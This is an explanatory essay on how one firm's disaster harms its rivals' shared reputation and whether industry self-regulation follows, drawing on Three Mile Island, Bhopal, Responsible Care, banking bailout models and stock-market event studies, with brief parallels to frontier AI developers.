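# Shared reputation and industry self-regulation after disasters, from nuclear power and chemicals to AI

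## How one firm's disaster becomes its rivals' problem

In industry self-regulation, firms set rules of conduct for themselves and monitor compliance through a body they control. Two of the best-known examples followed disasters. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the years after December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Nearly all the firms that joined had played no part in either accident, but the accidents had damaged them anyway, and another accident at somebody else's plant could damage them again. The same reasoning may apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

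### The two accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor core. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They also had no instrument for the water level over the core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, according to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation,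 1946–2009*. Nobody is known to have died from the accident. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray, and studies covering two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

Bhopal was far worse. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, which was majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide. Late on 2 December 1984, an operator noticed pressure rising in a tank that held about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic pesticide ingredient. About a ton of water had got in, apparently through a faulty valve, and the mixture was heating itself. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, lists the safeguards that were out of use that night. The tank's refrigeration unit had no coolant because the plant had needed it elsewhere. The scrubber,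 which neutralised escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare system had not worked for three months. At around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way and the gas spread over the city while people slept.

The death toll at Bhopal is disputed. Broughton gives about 3,800 immediate deaths and reports estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days. Chemistry World reports three totals, with 5,295 deaths in official records, 15,248 up to 1997 in a count by the state government's welfare commissioner, and 22,872 up to 2010 according to survivors' organisations. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the total above 22,000 and the number of people exposed above 570,000. The counts cover different periods, and survivors also accuse officials of recording some deaths as injuries. The lowest official total is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates for the first few days alone.

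### Shared names and who pays for them

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped granting operating licences to new plants. It resumed licensing for fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence, to a plant in Virginia, that August. The pause delayed companies that had never run the damaged reactor, and they then faced stricter rules on operator training and emergency planning. Public opinion also shifted, and Walker and Wellock cite a survey in which opponents of building more reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, although the public did not want existing plants closed.

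The chemical industry's reputation was also poor after Bhopal. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) cites a 1990 American poll that put the industry's public acceptability at 25 percent, with only tobacco lower. A single poll taken six years after the disaster cannot isolate Bhopal's effect, because a 1976 dioxin leak at Seveso, Italy, and many smaller accidents had also damaged the industry's reputation.

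When one firm's failure harms firms that had no part in it, economists and management scholars call the harm a spillover. Barnett and King (2008) describe an example in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms whose produce was clean.

The spillover happens because firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot, or do not, tell them apart. King, Lenox and Barnett in 2002 called this a reputation commons. It resembles a shared fishery, where a boat that takes too many fish keeps the whole extra catch but leaves less stock for every boat. In the same way, a salad grower who skimps on washing keeps all the money saved, but shoppers lose trust in every grower. Unlike fish, which are scarce whatever anyone believes about them, a reputation commons exists only to the extent that outsiders judge firms together, so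 it would disappear if shoppers could judge each grower separately.

An industry's shared reputation may be only as good as that of its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good. The textbook example of such a good is a flood wall, whose lowest stretch determines whether the town stays dry. A big chemical company with an excellent safety record therefore has a reason to care about safety at a small plating works nearby.

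A firm also has a reason to let others protect the industry's reputation. Free riding means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it, as when a resident of a block of flats uses the clean stairs but never takes a turn at cleaning them. A chemical firm that spends nothing on safety can likewise benefit from the good name its rivals earn by spending on it. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, trace modern doubts about voluntary bodies to Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that sharing a benefit is not enough to make people contribute to it. They add that in business, the firms that share a reputation most closely are often the ones that compete most directly. After a sweatshop scandal in 1995, some Californian clothing firms approached their main competitors about an alliance against sweatshops, but the competitors suspected a commercial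 trick and the efforts failed.

Self-regulation is nonetheless common. Gunningham counts at least 500 such arrangements in Australia alone, from advertising standards to rules for stock exchanges. Barnett and King describe how hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development to protect the scenery that drew guests to all their hotels. Critics say that industry bodies usually write weak standards, enforce them badly and punish offenders mildly and in secret, mainly to keep the government from intervening. The definition of self-regulation doesn't settle that dispute, because a body can have rules and monitors without changing how firms behave.

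### Three routes from one firm to the rest

Firms in one industry make similar things by similar methods, so news about one firm is some evidence about the others. Outsiders who lack the time or knowledge to check each firm judge it by what they know of the industry, and a dramatic failure strongly influences that judgment. This inference can be reasonable. Gunningham cites a count of 17 American chemical accidents between 1964 and 1989 that released chemicals in estimated volumes and toxicities greater than those at Bhopal, so an American who read about Bhopal had some grounds to worry about the local plant.

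People can also judge an industry by an accident that has little bearing on it. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had an entirely different design from American reactors and no containment building. Yet in a poll the following month, 78 percent of respondents opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Opposition had been growing since Three Mile Island, so Chernobyl does not explain the whole figure, but an industry spokesman conceded at the time, "We're in trouble." The public may even group different industries together. The president of the Canadian chemical producers' association complained that when a paint or plating company made a mistake, the headlines would be about chemicals.

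Regulators often apply one policy to a whole industry because they cannot tell good firms from bad, or find it cheaper not to try. The American government could not establish which companies had contributed to old toxic dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the Superfund clean-up programme. A uniform rule also leaves officials less room for corruption. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* attributes one such law, the American right-to-know act of 1986 on the storage and handling of toxic chemicals, to concerns triggered by the Bhopal disaster.

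A firm can suffer badly from another firm's disaster. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every nuclear utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant. New York's state government refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, claiming that nobody could evacuate the island in time. Although Shoreham had not had an accident, its owner eventually agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state.

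Insurers can spread harm in the same way. An insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones must charge both for the average risk, so a disaster at one firm raises premiums for all of them. Better information about individual firms reduces this effect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that insurers use the nuclear institute's plant ratings to set premiums.

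Activists with a grievance against a whole industry usually lack the means to rank its firms, so they pick one arbitrarily. Barnett and King point to the campaigns against Starbucks and Nike over working conditions, though their suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did, and in some cases better. Any firm in those industries could have been next. Yue and Ingram, however, cite research suggesting that activists often prefer to target responsible firms, because such firms are more likely to give in. A careful company would then be more exposed than if targets were chosen at random. It can answer a mistaken inference by proving that it is different, and it can ask a regulator to grade firms separately, but showing that it behaves well won't protect it from activists who chose it for that reason.

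### Shared blame and shared faults

In all three routes, a rival suffers because of how outsiders respond, even though its own plant is as safe as it was before the disaster. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, several firms' systems fail from one shared cause, such as a common component or method. Nuclear engineers first used the term for failures inside a single plant. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran through the same place. A defect in a single part can likewise cause failures at several companies that buy it.

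The presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident found that the same type of valve failure had occurred in eleven other instances, and that nobody had shared the lesson across the industry. These failures revealed a fault that several plants had in common, though they happened separately over time and so were not a single common-mode event. Public alarm after the accident was justified for operators with the same equipment, but operators with a different design faced it too, without having that particular fault.

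Bhopal is closer to a case of rivals sharing the blame for one firm's failures. Decisions at the plant had left its refrigeration and gas-cleaning equipment out of use, and Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia worked to much higher standards. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store methyl isocyanate in big tanks. In the late 1980s, major chemical companies still felt obliged to say publicly that they had no double standards between countries.

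A joint industry body would have to handle shared blame and shared faults differently. Blame may fade if outsiders learn to tell firms apart, or if the industry merely improves its publicity. But a shared fault stays dangerous even if no outsider knows about it, and firms can remove it only by telling one another what went wrong.

### The five claims

The hopeful account of self-regulation, in which a disaster pushes an industry into policing itself and so prevents the next one, needs five claims to be true:

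1. A failure at one firm harms its rivals.
2. The rivals recognise this.
3. They form a body to police one another.
4. The body changes how its members behave.
5. Disasters become rarer as a result.

There is good testimony that executives saw the danger. The founding chairman of the nuclear institute said of the companies licensed to run reactors, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Around 1990, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman told chemical executives that he kept hearing the same message at industry meetings, "Our license to operate is at stake." Dow, which had no connection with the Bhopal plant in 1984, says that the whole chemical industry learned from the disaster and created Responsible Care. Dow's account calls for some skepticism, because the company bought Union Carbide in 2001 and has an interest in portraying the industry as reformed.

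The Californian clothing firms recognised their common problem but still formed no alliance. Even when an industry body does exist, it can protect the industry's reputation without improving its members' conduct. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* summarises two findings by Andrew King, who co-wrote the spinach example. After Responsible Care began, chemical accidents did less damage to other firms' share prices, but the programme had not caused its members to improve their performance.

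Barnett and King warn against what the sociologist Mark Granovetter called "bad functionalism," which means observing that an institution exists, guessing what problem it might solve, and concluding that it arose to solve it. Avoiding this mistake requires measuring conditions before and after the institution appears, and being clear about which claim each measurement supports. Stock-market studies can measure harm to rivals but cannot show that anybody became more careful. Case histories show what executives understood and what they built. Comparisons between industries help to explain why some form a self-regulatory body and others do not, while plant-level statistics provide evidence about conduct and sometimes about accidents. Experiments can test whether hearing of one firm's failure makes people trust its rivals less, though only in an artificial setting. Formal models can be used to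 work out whether firms that understand the shared danger would choose to be more careful, but they provide no facts about real industries. The claim that disasters become rarer is the hardest to test, because disasters are already rare and a decade without one may owe more to luck than to any institution.

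## Theory: when shared harm makes rivals careful

A firm that would lose money from a rival's disaster wants the rival to be careful, but this gives it no new reason to spend on its own safety. A hypothetical industry of five firms shows how much the two motives can differ.

### The arithmetic of a shared name

In a hypothetical industry of five firms, each can spend $2.5 million a year on care, which cuts its yearly chance of a disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent. A disaster costs the firm that has it $40 million. It also costs each of the four rivals $20 million, because outsiders blame the whole industry, so the total damage is $120 million.

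Care therefore saves the firm 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 a year, less than the 2.5 it costs, but it saves the five firms together 0.04 × 120 = 4.8. The table gives one firm's expected yearly cost, including any spending on care.

| | Four rivals careful | Four rivals careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Firm is careless | 2.8 | 6.0 |

Each firm saves 0.9 by being careless, whatever its rivals do. All five firms are therefore careless, and each pays 6.0 when it could have paid 3.7.

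A shared reputation can even make firms less careful. If outsiders knew which firm was at fault and made it bear the whole loss of 120, care would save that firm 4.8, and it would pay for care without outside pressure. When the same damage is spread over five firms, the culprit bears only a third of it, so it gains less from taking care. If the harm to rivals instead comes on top of the culprit's own loss, the culprit's incentive doesn't change.

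A penalty closes the gap if a careless firm expects to lose more than 0.9 a year to it. If inspectors catch three careless firms in ten, the penalty must be above 3. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or a higher premium from an insurer that sees the inspection results, as in nuclear power. The rivals could also pay the firm to be careful. Each rival gains 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 a year from that firm's care, so the four together gain 3.2, well above the missing 0.9. But payment gives every firm a reason to exaggerate what care costs it, and the four still have to agree on who pays.

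### A fault that all five share

Now suppose all five firms use the same component. Each year it has a 5 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Such a failure costs each user 60, with 40 from direct damage and 20 from outsiders' blame. A firm can pay 2.5 a year for a substitute that does not fail.

A firm that switches alone pays 2.5 to avoid direct damage worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 a year, and outsiders still blame it when any of the other four fails. If outsiders can tell that its equipment is different, it also escapes the blame, saves 3 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If all five switch together, each comes out 0.5 ahead, since nothing then fails.

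An agreement to replace the component is also easier to keep than an agreement to take care. Suppose one firm's failure is enough to discredit the industry. Once four firms have switched, the fifth can save the full 3 by switching too, at a cost of 2.5, so it gains 0.5 by keeping its word. A firm that broke an agreement to take care would gain 0.9. The firms therefore need confidence in one another more than they need penalties. But if one firm cannot afford the substitute or never hears of the fault, the others each lose 0.5, because they have spent 2.5 to save 2.

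If an industry's reputation is a "weak link" good, only as strong as its worst member, a firm's effort helps only if every other firm matches it. Pessimism is then a larger danger than free riding. A firm that shirks hurts itself too, but a firm that expects one laggard has no reason to do better than the laggard. The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. If each firm has a 95 percent chance of following through, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent in an industry of five firms but only 8 percent in an industry of fifty. Strong firms would do better to spend their money on helping the weakest member than on raising their own standards.

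Real industries mix the two patterns. A chemical plant that takes care reduces the number of accidents whether or not other plants are careful, but one spectacular accident anywhere in the industry may undo the careful plants' good reputation.

### How newcomers inherit a bad name

These examples treat outsiders' blame as a fixed amount. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled where that blame comes from. In each period, a customer meets a supplier and offers it either valuable work or less valuable work on which cheating does less damage. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating now against the business they would lose later. The customer knows how common each type is in the group, but does not always find out when a particular supplier has cheated before.

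This partial knowledge creates the shared reputation. But customers must know something about individual suppliers, or none would have a record to protect.

Two opposite situations can each sustain themselves. When opportunists behave honestly, a clean record is good evidence, so customers give valuable work to any supplier that has one, and the record is worth keeping. In the simplest version of the model, an opportunist stays honest if

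G < δx(B − b)

where G is the gain from cheating, x is the chance that a customer learns of past cheating, and B and b are what the supplier earns from valuable and humbler work. The factor δ reduces the value of later income, both because it comes later and because the supplier may have left the trade by then. If B is 10, b is 4, x is 30 percent and δ is 0.9, honesty pays as long as cheating brings in less than 1.62. When opportunists cheat, by contrast, customers know that many clean records belong to cheats whom nobody has caught, and they offer everyone the humbler work. A clean record then earns nothing, so any gain from cheating is enough.

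Tirole then supposed that a one-off temptation leads every opportunist to cheat in a single period. These suppliers have permanently stained their records and, in the model, no longer gain by reforming. Their presence makes customers suspicious of everyone. A newcomer cannot prove that it is new, so customers treat its clean record like that of an undetected cheat. If the suspicion will last long enough, the newcomer does better by cheating from the start. The number of cheats therefore does not fall as the old ones leave, and the next newcomers face the same suspicion, which Tirole called "the original sin of their elders." A brief crackdown also fails, because customers need several periods of honest behaviour before they trust anyone again.

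Tirole offered this ratchet as a suggestive example and did not prove that bad reputations always outlast good ones. The version published three years later, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), includes conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. The model is about individuals, such as officials who take bribes, and Barnett and King describe how management scholars later applied its logic to industries. The model fits small, obscure firms better than a large chemical producer, whose customers and regulators have decades of records to consult.

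Tirole also applied the model to a manufacturer's workforce. A car buyer does not know who built the car, so the firm has to discipline its workers itself, by finding out who did poor work and dismissing them. Dismissal is a serious threat only if belonging to the group is valuable, and it is least valuable when the group's reputation is bad. An industry association that starts work just after a disaster may therefore have little to threaten its members with.

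### Can rivals govern themselves?

The ecologist Garrett Hardin shared Mancur Olson's pessimism about voluntary cooperation and wrote in 1968, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Users of a shared resource, like the careless firm in the table, have a reason to break any agreement. As Barnett and King point out, this reasoning implies that self-regulatory bodies would never form. It leaves two remedies, government control and private ownership, but nobody can divide an industry's reputation among private owners.

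The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged this view in 1990 by comparing communities that shared aquifers, fisheries and forests. Many had governed themselves successfully. She argued that users could protect a common resource when they could negotiate rules, see whether others kept them, and enforce them. In some New England communities, for example, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes (Lenox, 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a South Australian lobster fishery where lower catch limits raised the fishermen's profits and kept the stock healthier.

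Negotiation is the easiest of Ostrom's conditions for an industry to meet, at least if it has few firms and they already belong to a trade association. Observation is harder than in a fishery, because neglected maintenance may show no sign for years, whereas a large catch is visible on the quay. In the five-firm industry, a careless firm has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a careful one about 90 percent. Accident records alone would rarely show which firms were careless, so the firms would have to inspect one another.

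Enforcement is harder still. Lenox notes that firms cannot lawfully destroy a rival's property, and that antitrust law forbids them to boycott a rival together or raise its prices. An offender can leave the programme rather than accept a punishment, so the largest usable penalty is whatever membership is worth to that firm. If inspectors catch three careless firms in ten, membership must be worth more than 3 to each firm, or the careless ones will quit rather than pay.

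Voluntary membership also attracts the firms with the worst records, because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection. Once a firm has joined, it may relax because membership protects it. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Some sociologists reply that shame and professional norms can keep members in line without formal penalties. But Andrew King and Lenox studied the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Yue and Ingram are more hopeful. They argue that an industry can overcome the obstacles Olson foresaw if its self-regulatory body has effective sanctions and can exclude offenders.

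### Escaping the shared name

A careful firm might prefer to distinguish itself from its rivals. In the five-firm industry, rivals' disasters cost it 4 a year when all of them are careless. If it takes care and can prove that it does, its yearly cost falls from 6.0 to 2.9, not counting the expense of proving it. Such proof is worth less as rivals improve, because careful rivals' disasters would cost the firm only 0.8 a year.

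It is hard for a firm to prove its performance on its own. Lenox observes that outsiders can make little use of one firm's detailed figures if its competitors publish none, and that disclosing more may give activists more to attack. A recognised scheme can help if outsiders believe that membership indicates good performance. Barnett and King draw on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling to set out what such a scheme requires. Membership must be too expensive for poor performers but worth the expense for good ones. A credible party, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for instance by choosing whose products to buy.

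These requirements make the weak-link problem harder to solve. An association that wants to improve the industry's worst firms needs them to join, but if every firm is a member, membership does not help anyone tell firms apart. The association may have to choose between protecting the whole industry and certifying its best firms.

Firms that defend their industry's reputation together may later decide to defend only their own. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, followed forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia through two decades of environmental protest, using 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. The forest companies first paid for a $1 million advertising campaign together and founded a joint public-relations body. In 1998 some of them began to manage their reputations separately, and salmon farmers did the same in 2003. Earlier scholars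 had explained such moves as attempts to gain an advantage over competitors, but Winn and colleagues found that firms also made them to survive. These cases show that a joint defence can break down while the threat to the industry continues, although two industries in one province cannot establish how common this is. If the strongest firms left, the association would have weaker members and a smaller budget.

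### The threat of law

A government can impose penalties that rival firms cannot. Lenox notes that an industry may avoid costly regulation by showing legislators that it can police itself. In a related argument for Responsible Care, the American chemical association said that self-regulation could cut pollution more cheaply than laws could.

But avoiding a law benefits every firm, including those that did nothing to avoid it. Kathleen Segerson and Na Li Dawson showed in 2001, as Lenox reports, why some firms may still contribute. Suppose the government will impose a rule costing each of the five firms 3 a year unless at least three of them take care. If exactly three do, each knows that the rule will be imposed if it stops. Taking care costs each of them 0.9 more than it saves, which is less than the 3 the rule would cost, so they continue. The other two firms avoid the rule without taking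 care. Three careful firms are better than none when accidents are independent, but they do little for an industry that outsiders judge by its worst member.

The threat of sanctions may also lead firms to offer reassurance instead of improving safety. Barnett and King note that an industry body can hold off sanctions by improving its members' performance, but also by coordinating their lobbying, paying for advertisements or issuing soothing information after an accident. If these tactics cost less than taking care and officials cannot tell whether safety has improved, firms will choose them.

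Self-regulation also has to last, and a firm that joined a programme to prevent a law has less reason to comply once legislators have moved on. In 1997, Gunningham and Joseph Rees asked what sustains self-regulation. They thought economists had overlooked it by concentrating on individual firms, and regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. They gave weight to what they called industrial morality, but also to external pressure and the roles of the state and third parties.

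In an earlier study of the chemical industry, Gunningham argued that most firms may be willing to comply, but that their compliance may ultimately depend on someone coercing the minority who free-ride. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on." A regulatory backstop, meaning a public regulator able to punish a firm that ignores its industry's own body, can provide that coercion. It penalizes quitting, so a firm can't escape punishment by leaving the industry body. It also assures the willing firms that a careless competitor will not undercut them. In the five-firm industry, an expected penalty just above 0.9 would make every firm careful and cut each firm's cost from 6.0 to 3.7, so all five could sensibly lobby for the penalty, even though none would want to be the only firm subject to it.

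### Safety in failing together

Everything so far assumes that the government punishes the whole industry after a disaster. Banking economists have explored the opposite assumption, that the government rescues firms when enough of them fail at once.

Acharya and Yorulmazer argue in *Too many to fail* that a regulator's best response to bank failures depends on how many banks fail. If a few fail, the surviving banks can buy them. If many fail, there are too few buyers, and the regulator does best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as one another, so that any failures happen together. The incentive is stronger for small banks, which cannot count on a rescue if they fail alone.

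*Too Correlated to Fail* (Chari, 2014) gives an example in which banks lend on houses in New York or Florida. Each state has a 5 percent chance of a housing collapse, and the two never collapse together. In a collapse, 30 percent of that state's mortgages fail, compared with 10 percent otherwise. A mortgage that doesn't fail returns $1.50 per dollar lent. The government pays off all failed mortgages if more than 25 percent fail nationally. Without that policy, a cautious bank would split its lending between the states.

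If every other bank lends only in New York, however, the remaining bank does best to join them. If New York collapses, the government rescues every bank, so a bank that split its lending between the two states does no better than the others. If Florida collapses, the bank that split its lending gets back $1.20 per dollar while the others get $1.35, and the government does not rescue it because the system is not in danger. The rescue policy makes this herding possible but not certain, because it would also be stable for every bank to split its lending. Mortgage defaults would then never be numerous enough to trigger a rescue.

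Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result for banks that rely on short-term borrowing. A central bank can help these banks in a crisis by cutting interest rates, but this affects the entire economy, and much of its cost is the same whether few banks are in trouble or many. Cutting rates is worthwhile only when many banks are in trouble, so each bank's gamble makes the others' gambles safer. As Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." This is collective moral hazard, in which a bank's protection from loss depends on others having taken the same risk. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because many small banks can make the same bet.

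The profits from surviving discourage banks from herding. A bank that stays healthy while others fail can buy their assets cheaply and face fewer competitors. Farhi and Tirole explain that in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks choose the same risks only if a rescue when all fail is worth more than the profit from surviving when a rival fails. Acharya and Yorulmazer show in a companion paper, *Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, that lending healthy banks money to buy failed ones gives banks a reason to take different risks. Wagner and Zeng (2023), in *Too-many-to-fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes*, propose assigning banks to groups in advance and rescuing a bank only when its own group's investment fails. A bank that abandoned its assigned investment to copy other banks would then get no help when they failed.

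There is evidence that governments behave as these models assume. Wagner and Zeng cite research showing that regulators in developing countries were more lenient towards a failing bank when the banking system was weak. They also cite a review of 33 banking crises in which governments generally stepped in, whereas the failure of a single bank usually left shareholders with the losses. It is harder to show that banks choose similar risks because they expect a rescue, since banks also end up with similar assets for other reasons, such as buying shares in pools of one another's loans to spread their risks.

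Outside banking, relief need not be cash. A government might cap the industry's liability or relax a rule, or a regulator might leave plants open because the public could not manage if they all closed at once. In the shared-component example, relief worth more than 10 to each firm would stop the five from replacing the component together. Each would then expect to lose less than 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 a year by keeping it, which is less than the cost of the substitute.

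### What decides between caution and recklessness

A shared reputation does little to stop firms from herding. Suppose two firms each choose between two components, each of which fails in 5 percent of years, but never in the same year as the other. If both firms choose the same component, each has a 5 percent chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 3 a year. If they choose different ones, each has a 5 percent chance of losing 40 through its own failure and a 5 percent chance of losing 20 through blame for its rival's, which is the same expected loss. The firms are therefore indifferent, and relief of any size that arrives only when both fail will lead them to choose the same component.

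If outsiders instead blame only the firm at fault, and the survivor wins customers worth 15, using a different component from the rival costs 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 a year, against 2 for using the same one. The firms would prefer to match only if the relief exceeded 15. Shared blame removes the survivor's profit, which is the main thing that keeps firms from herding in the banking models.

Whether rival firms become cautious depends largely on what they expect the government to do after a joint failure. If they expect punishment, or expect to bear their own losses, they have a common interest in removing a shared fault. They can do so if they learn about the fault in time and trust one another to pay for fixing it. For faults particular to one firm, they also need inspections and a penalty that an offender cannot avoid by leaving the industry association. If they expect relief, meeting and sharing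 information could just as well help them settle on the same risks.

A threat of punishment is only as believable as the government's willingness to bear the consequences of carrying it out. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could stop licensing new reactors without cutting off the electricity from most of those already running. Closing every reactor in the country would have been far more disruptive, and a similar difficulty could arise with AI developers if enough hospitals and banks came to rely on models with a common fault. Farhi and Tirole propose limiting banks' short-term debt before a crisis. The industrial equivalent would be a limit on how many essential plants may depend on one component, which a regulator could enforce one plant at a time.

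## Stock-market studies of harm to rivals

In the five-firm examples, each rival lost an assumed $20 million when one firm had a disaster. Researchers have estimated the real losses mainly from share prices, which react within hours and are available for every listed company. Their results range from large losses to small gains, depending on the accident, the industry and how many days of price changes they include.

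### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path after a piece of news. The expected path comes from the share's own history. Barnett and King, whose work on chemical accidents is the fullest test of the shared-reputation theory, compared each company's daily returns with those of the whole market over the 254 days before an accident. They then fitted a line:

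expected return = a + b × market return

Here b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is its usual return on a day when the market is flat.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.8 for a chemical company. On the day of a rival's accident, the market rises 1 percent, so the company's shares should rise 0.8 percent. They fall 0.5 percent instead, an abnormal return of −1.3 percent. The next day the market falls 0.5 percent, so the shares should fall 0.4 percent. They fall 0.6 percent, an abnormal return of −0.2 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.5 percent.

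Researchers have to choose how many days of abnormal returns to add up. A short window may end before investors know how bad the accident was, and a long one includes unrelated news. Barnett and King stopped after five days. Even over five days, one company's figure means little, because shares move for many reasons. In their data, the standard deviation of the five-day abnormal return was almost 10 percentage points, far larger than any effect they were looking for. An effect of one point can be detected only by averaging over many firms and accidents.

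### Chemical accidents from 1980 to 2000

Barnett and King searched newspapers and wire services for fires, explosions and leaks. They found 359 possible accidents, of which 123 were relevant and had enough detail. From these they dropped 15 that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme. That left 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries. Their sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations, including diversified companies for which chemicals were a sideline.

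An accident of average severity, with three or four injured employees, cost the responsible firm about 1.4 percent of its share value. A death cost it another 2.6 percent. The table shows how much an average accident cost other firms in the same narrow line of business.

| Period | Loss to other firms | Share of all observations |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | about 0.3% | 4% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about 1.1% | 17% |
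| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible | 79% |

In the middle period, each rival lost nearly as much as the culprit usually did. With several rivals of similar size, most of the damage fell on firms that had done nothing wrong. People in the industry had noticed the change too, and Monsanto's director for environmental communication said after Bhopal, "Every chemical incident becomes a national story now."

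Barnett and King found that before the programme began, an accident at a member of the chemical industry's trade association hurt other firms' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. After it began, a member's accident hurt them by about 0.3 points less than a non-member's. Accidents at non-members did not become significantly less harmful. When another firm had the accident, members' shares fell as much as non-members' did. The programme therefore seems to have reduced the harm that members' accidents did to other firms without protecting members from other firms' accidents.

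This result makes it hard to explain why firms joined. Non-members got the same protection for free, and Olson expected free riding in just that situation. Barnett and King leave the question open. They also decline to say whether losses of this size led the industry to act, and think that firms mostly feared another very large accident.

### How much weight the chemical result can bear

The statistical model explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices. A low figure is unsurprising because accidents at other companies are unlikely to account for most of a share's price movement in a week. The average effect can still be accurate when individual cases vary widely, provided that no other news regularly coincided with the accidents.

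The small number of early accidents is a more serious weakness. The analysis has 30,751 observations, each pairing one firm with one accident. If roughly the same number of firms traded each year, the 4 percent that predate Bhopal come from about four accidents. Barnett and King report margins of error about as small as 30,751 independent observations would give, but the reactions of hundreds of chemical firms to the same accident in the same week are not independent. One good week for chemical shares could have changed the pre-Bhopal average noticeably. The evidence that losses fell after 1989 comes from many more accidents, perhaps 16 before and 73 after, so it is stronger than the evidence that losses rose after Bhopal.

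Memories of Bhopal might have faded, so Barnett and King added the number of days since the disaster to their model and found that it had no significant effect. This check is imperfect because one version of the variable overlaps heavily with the division into periods, and including it weakens the evidence that losses rose after Bhopal. The difference between members and non-members is better evidence against fading memory, which should have softened the reaction to accidents at both. The difference also counts against the explanation that the 1986 right-to-know law had made accidents less surprising, since the law covered non-members too. But members tended to be larger companies in more toxic lines of business, and Bhopal may have drawn unusual attention to such companies that wore off after a few years.

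Even if Responsible Care did cause the change, it need not have made any plant safer. The model compares accidents with similar numbers of deaths and injuries, so the result reflects a change in how investors reacted to an accident and cannot be explained by fewer or less severe accidents. Investors may have believed that members' plants were now better run, or they may have expected calmer neighbours and fewer new laws. Barnett and King favour the second explanation. The programme's first requirement was outreach to local communities, and a city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this remains an inference. It fits King's other finding that members did not improve, although that research measured pollution, which is a poor guide to explosion risk. King later told the Tuck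 School of Business that self-regulatory bodies may "gain undue credence" with regulators and the public.

### Shares after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

Bhopal had a surprisingly small effect on the stocks of other chemical companies. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, divided American chemical companies into those that used cyanates or isocyanates, the family of chemicals that leaked at Bhopal, and those that did not. Over the first five trading days, Union Carbide lost 26 percent, the users of these chemicals lost 1.9 percent, and the other companies lost 1.2 percent. The losses for the two groups were significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Both groups had recovered completely within about four weeks, while Union Carbide was still down by about a quarter.

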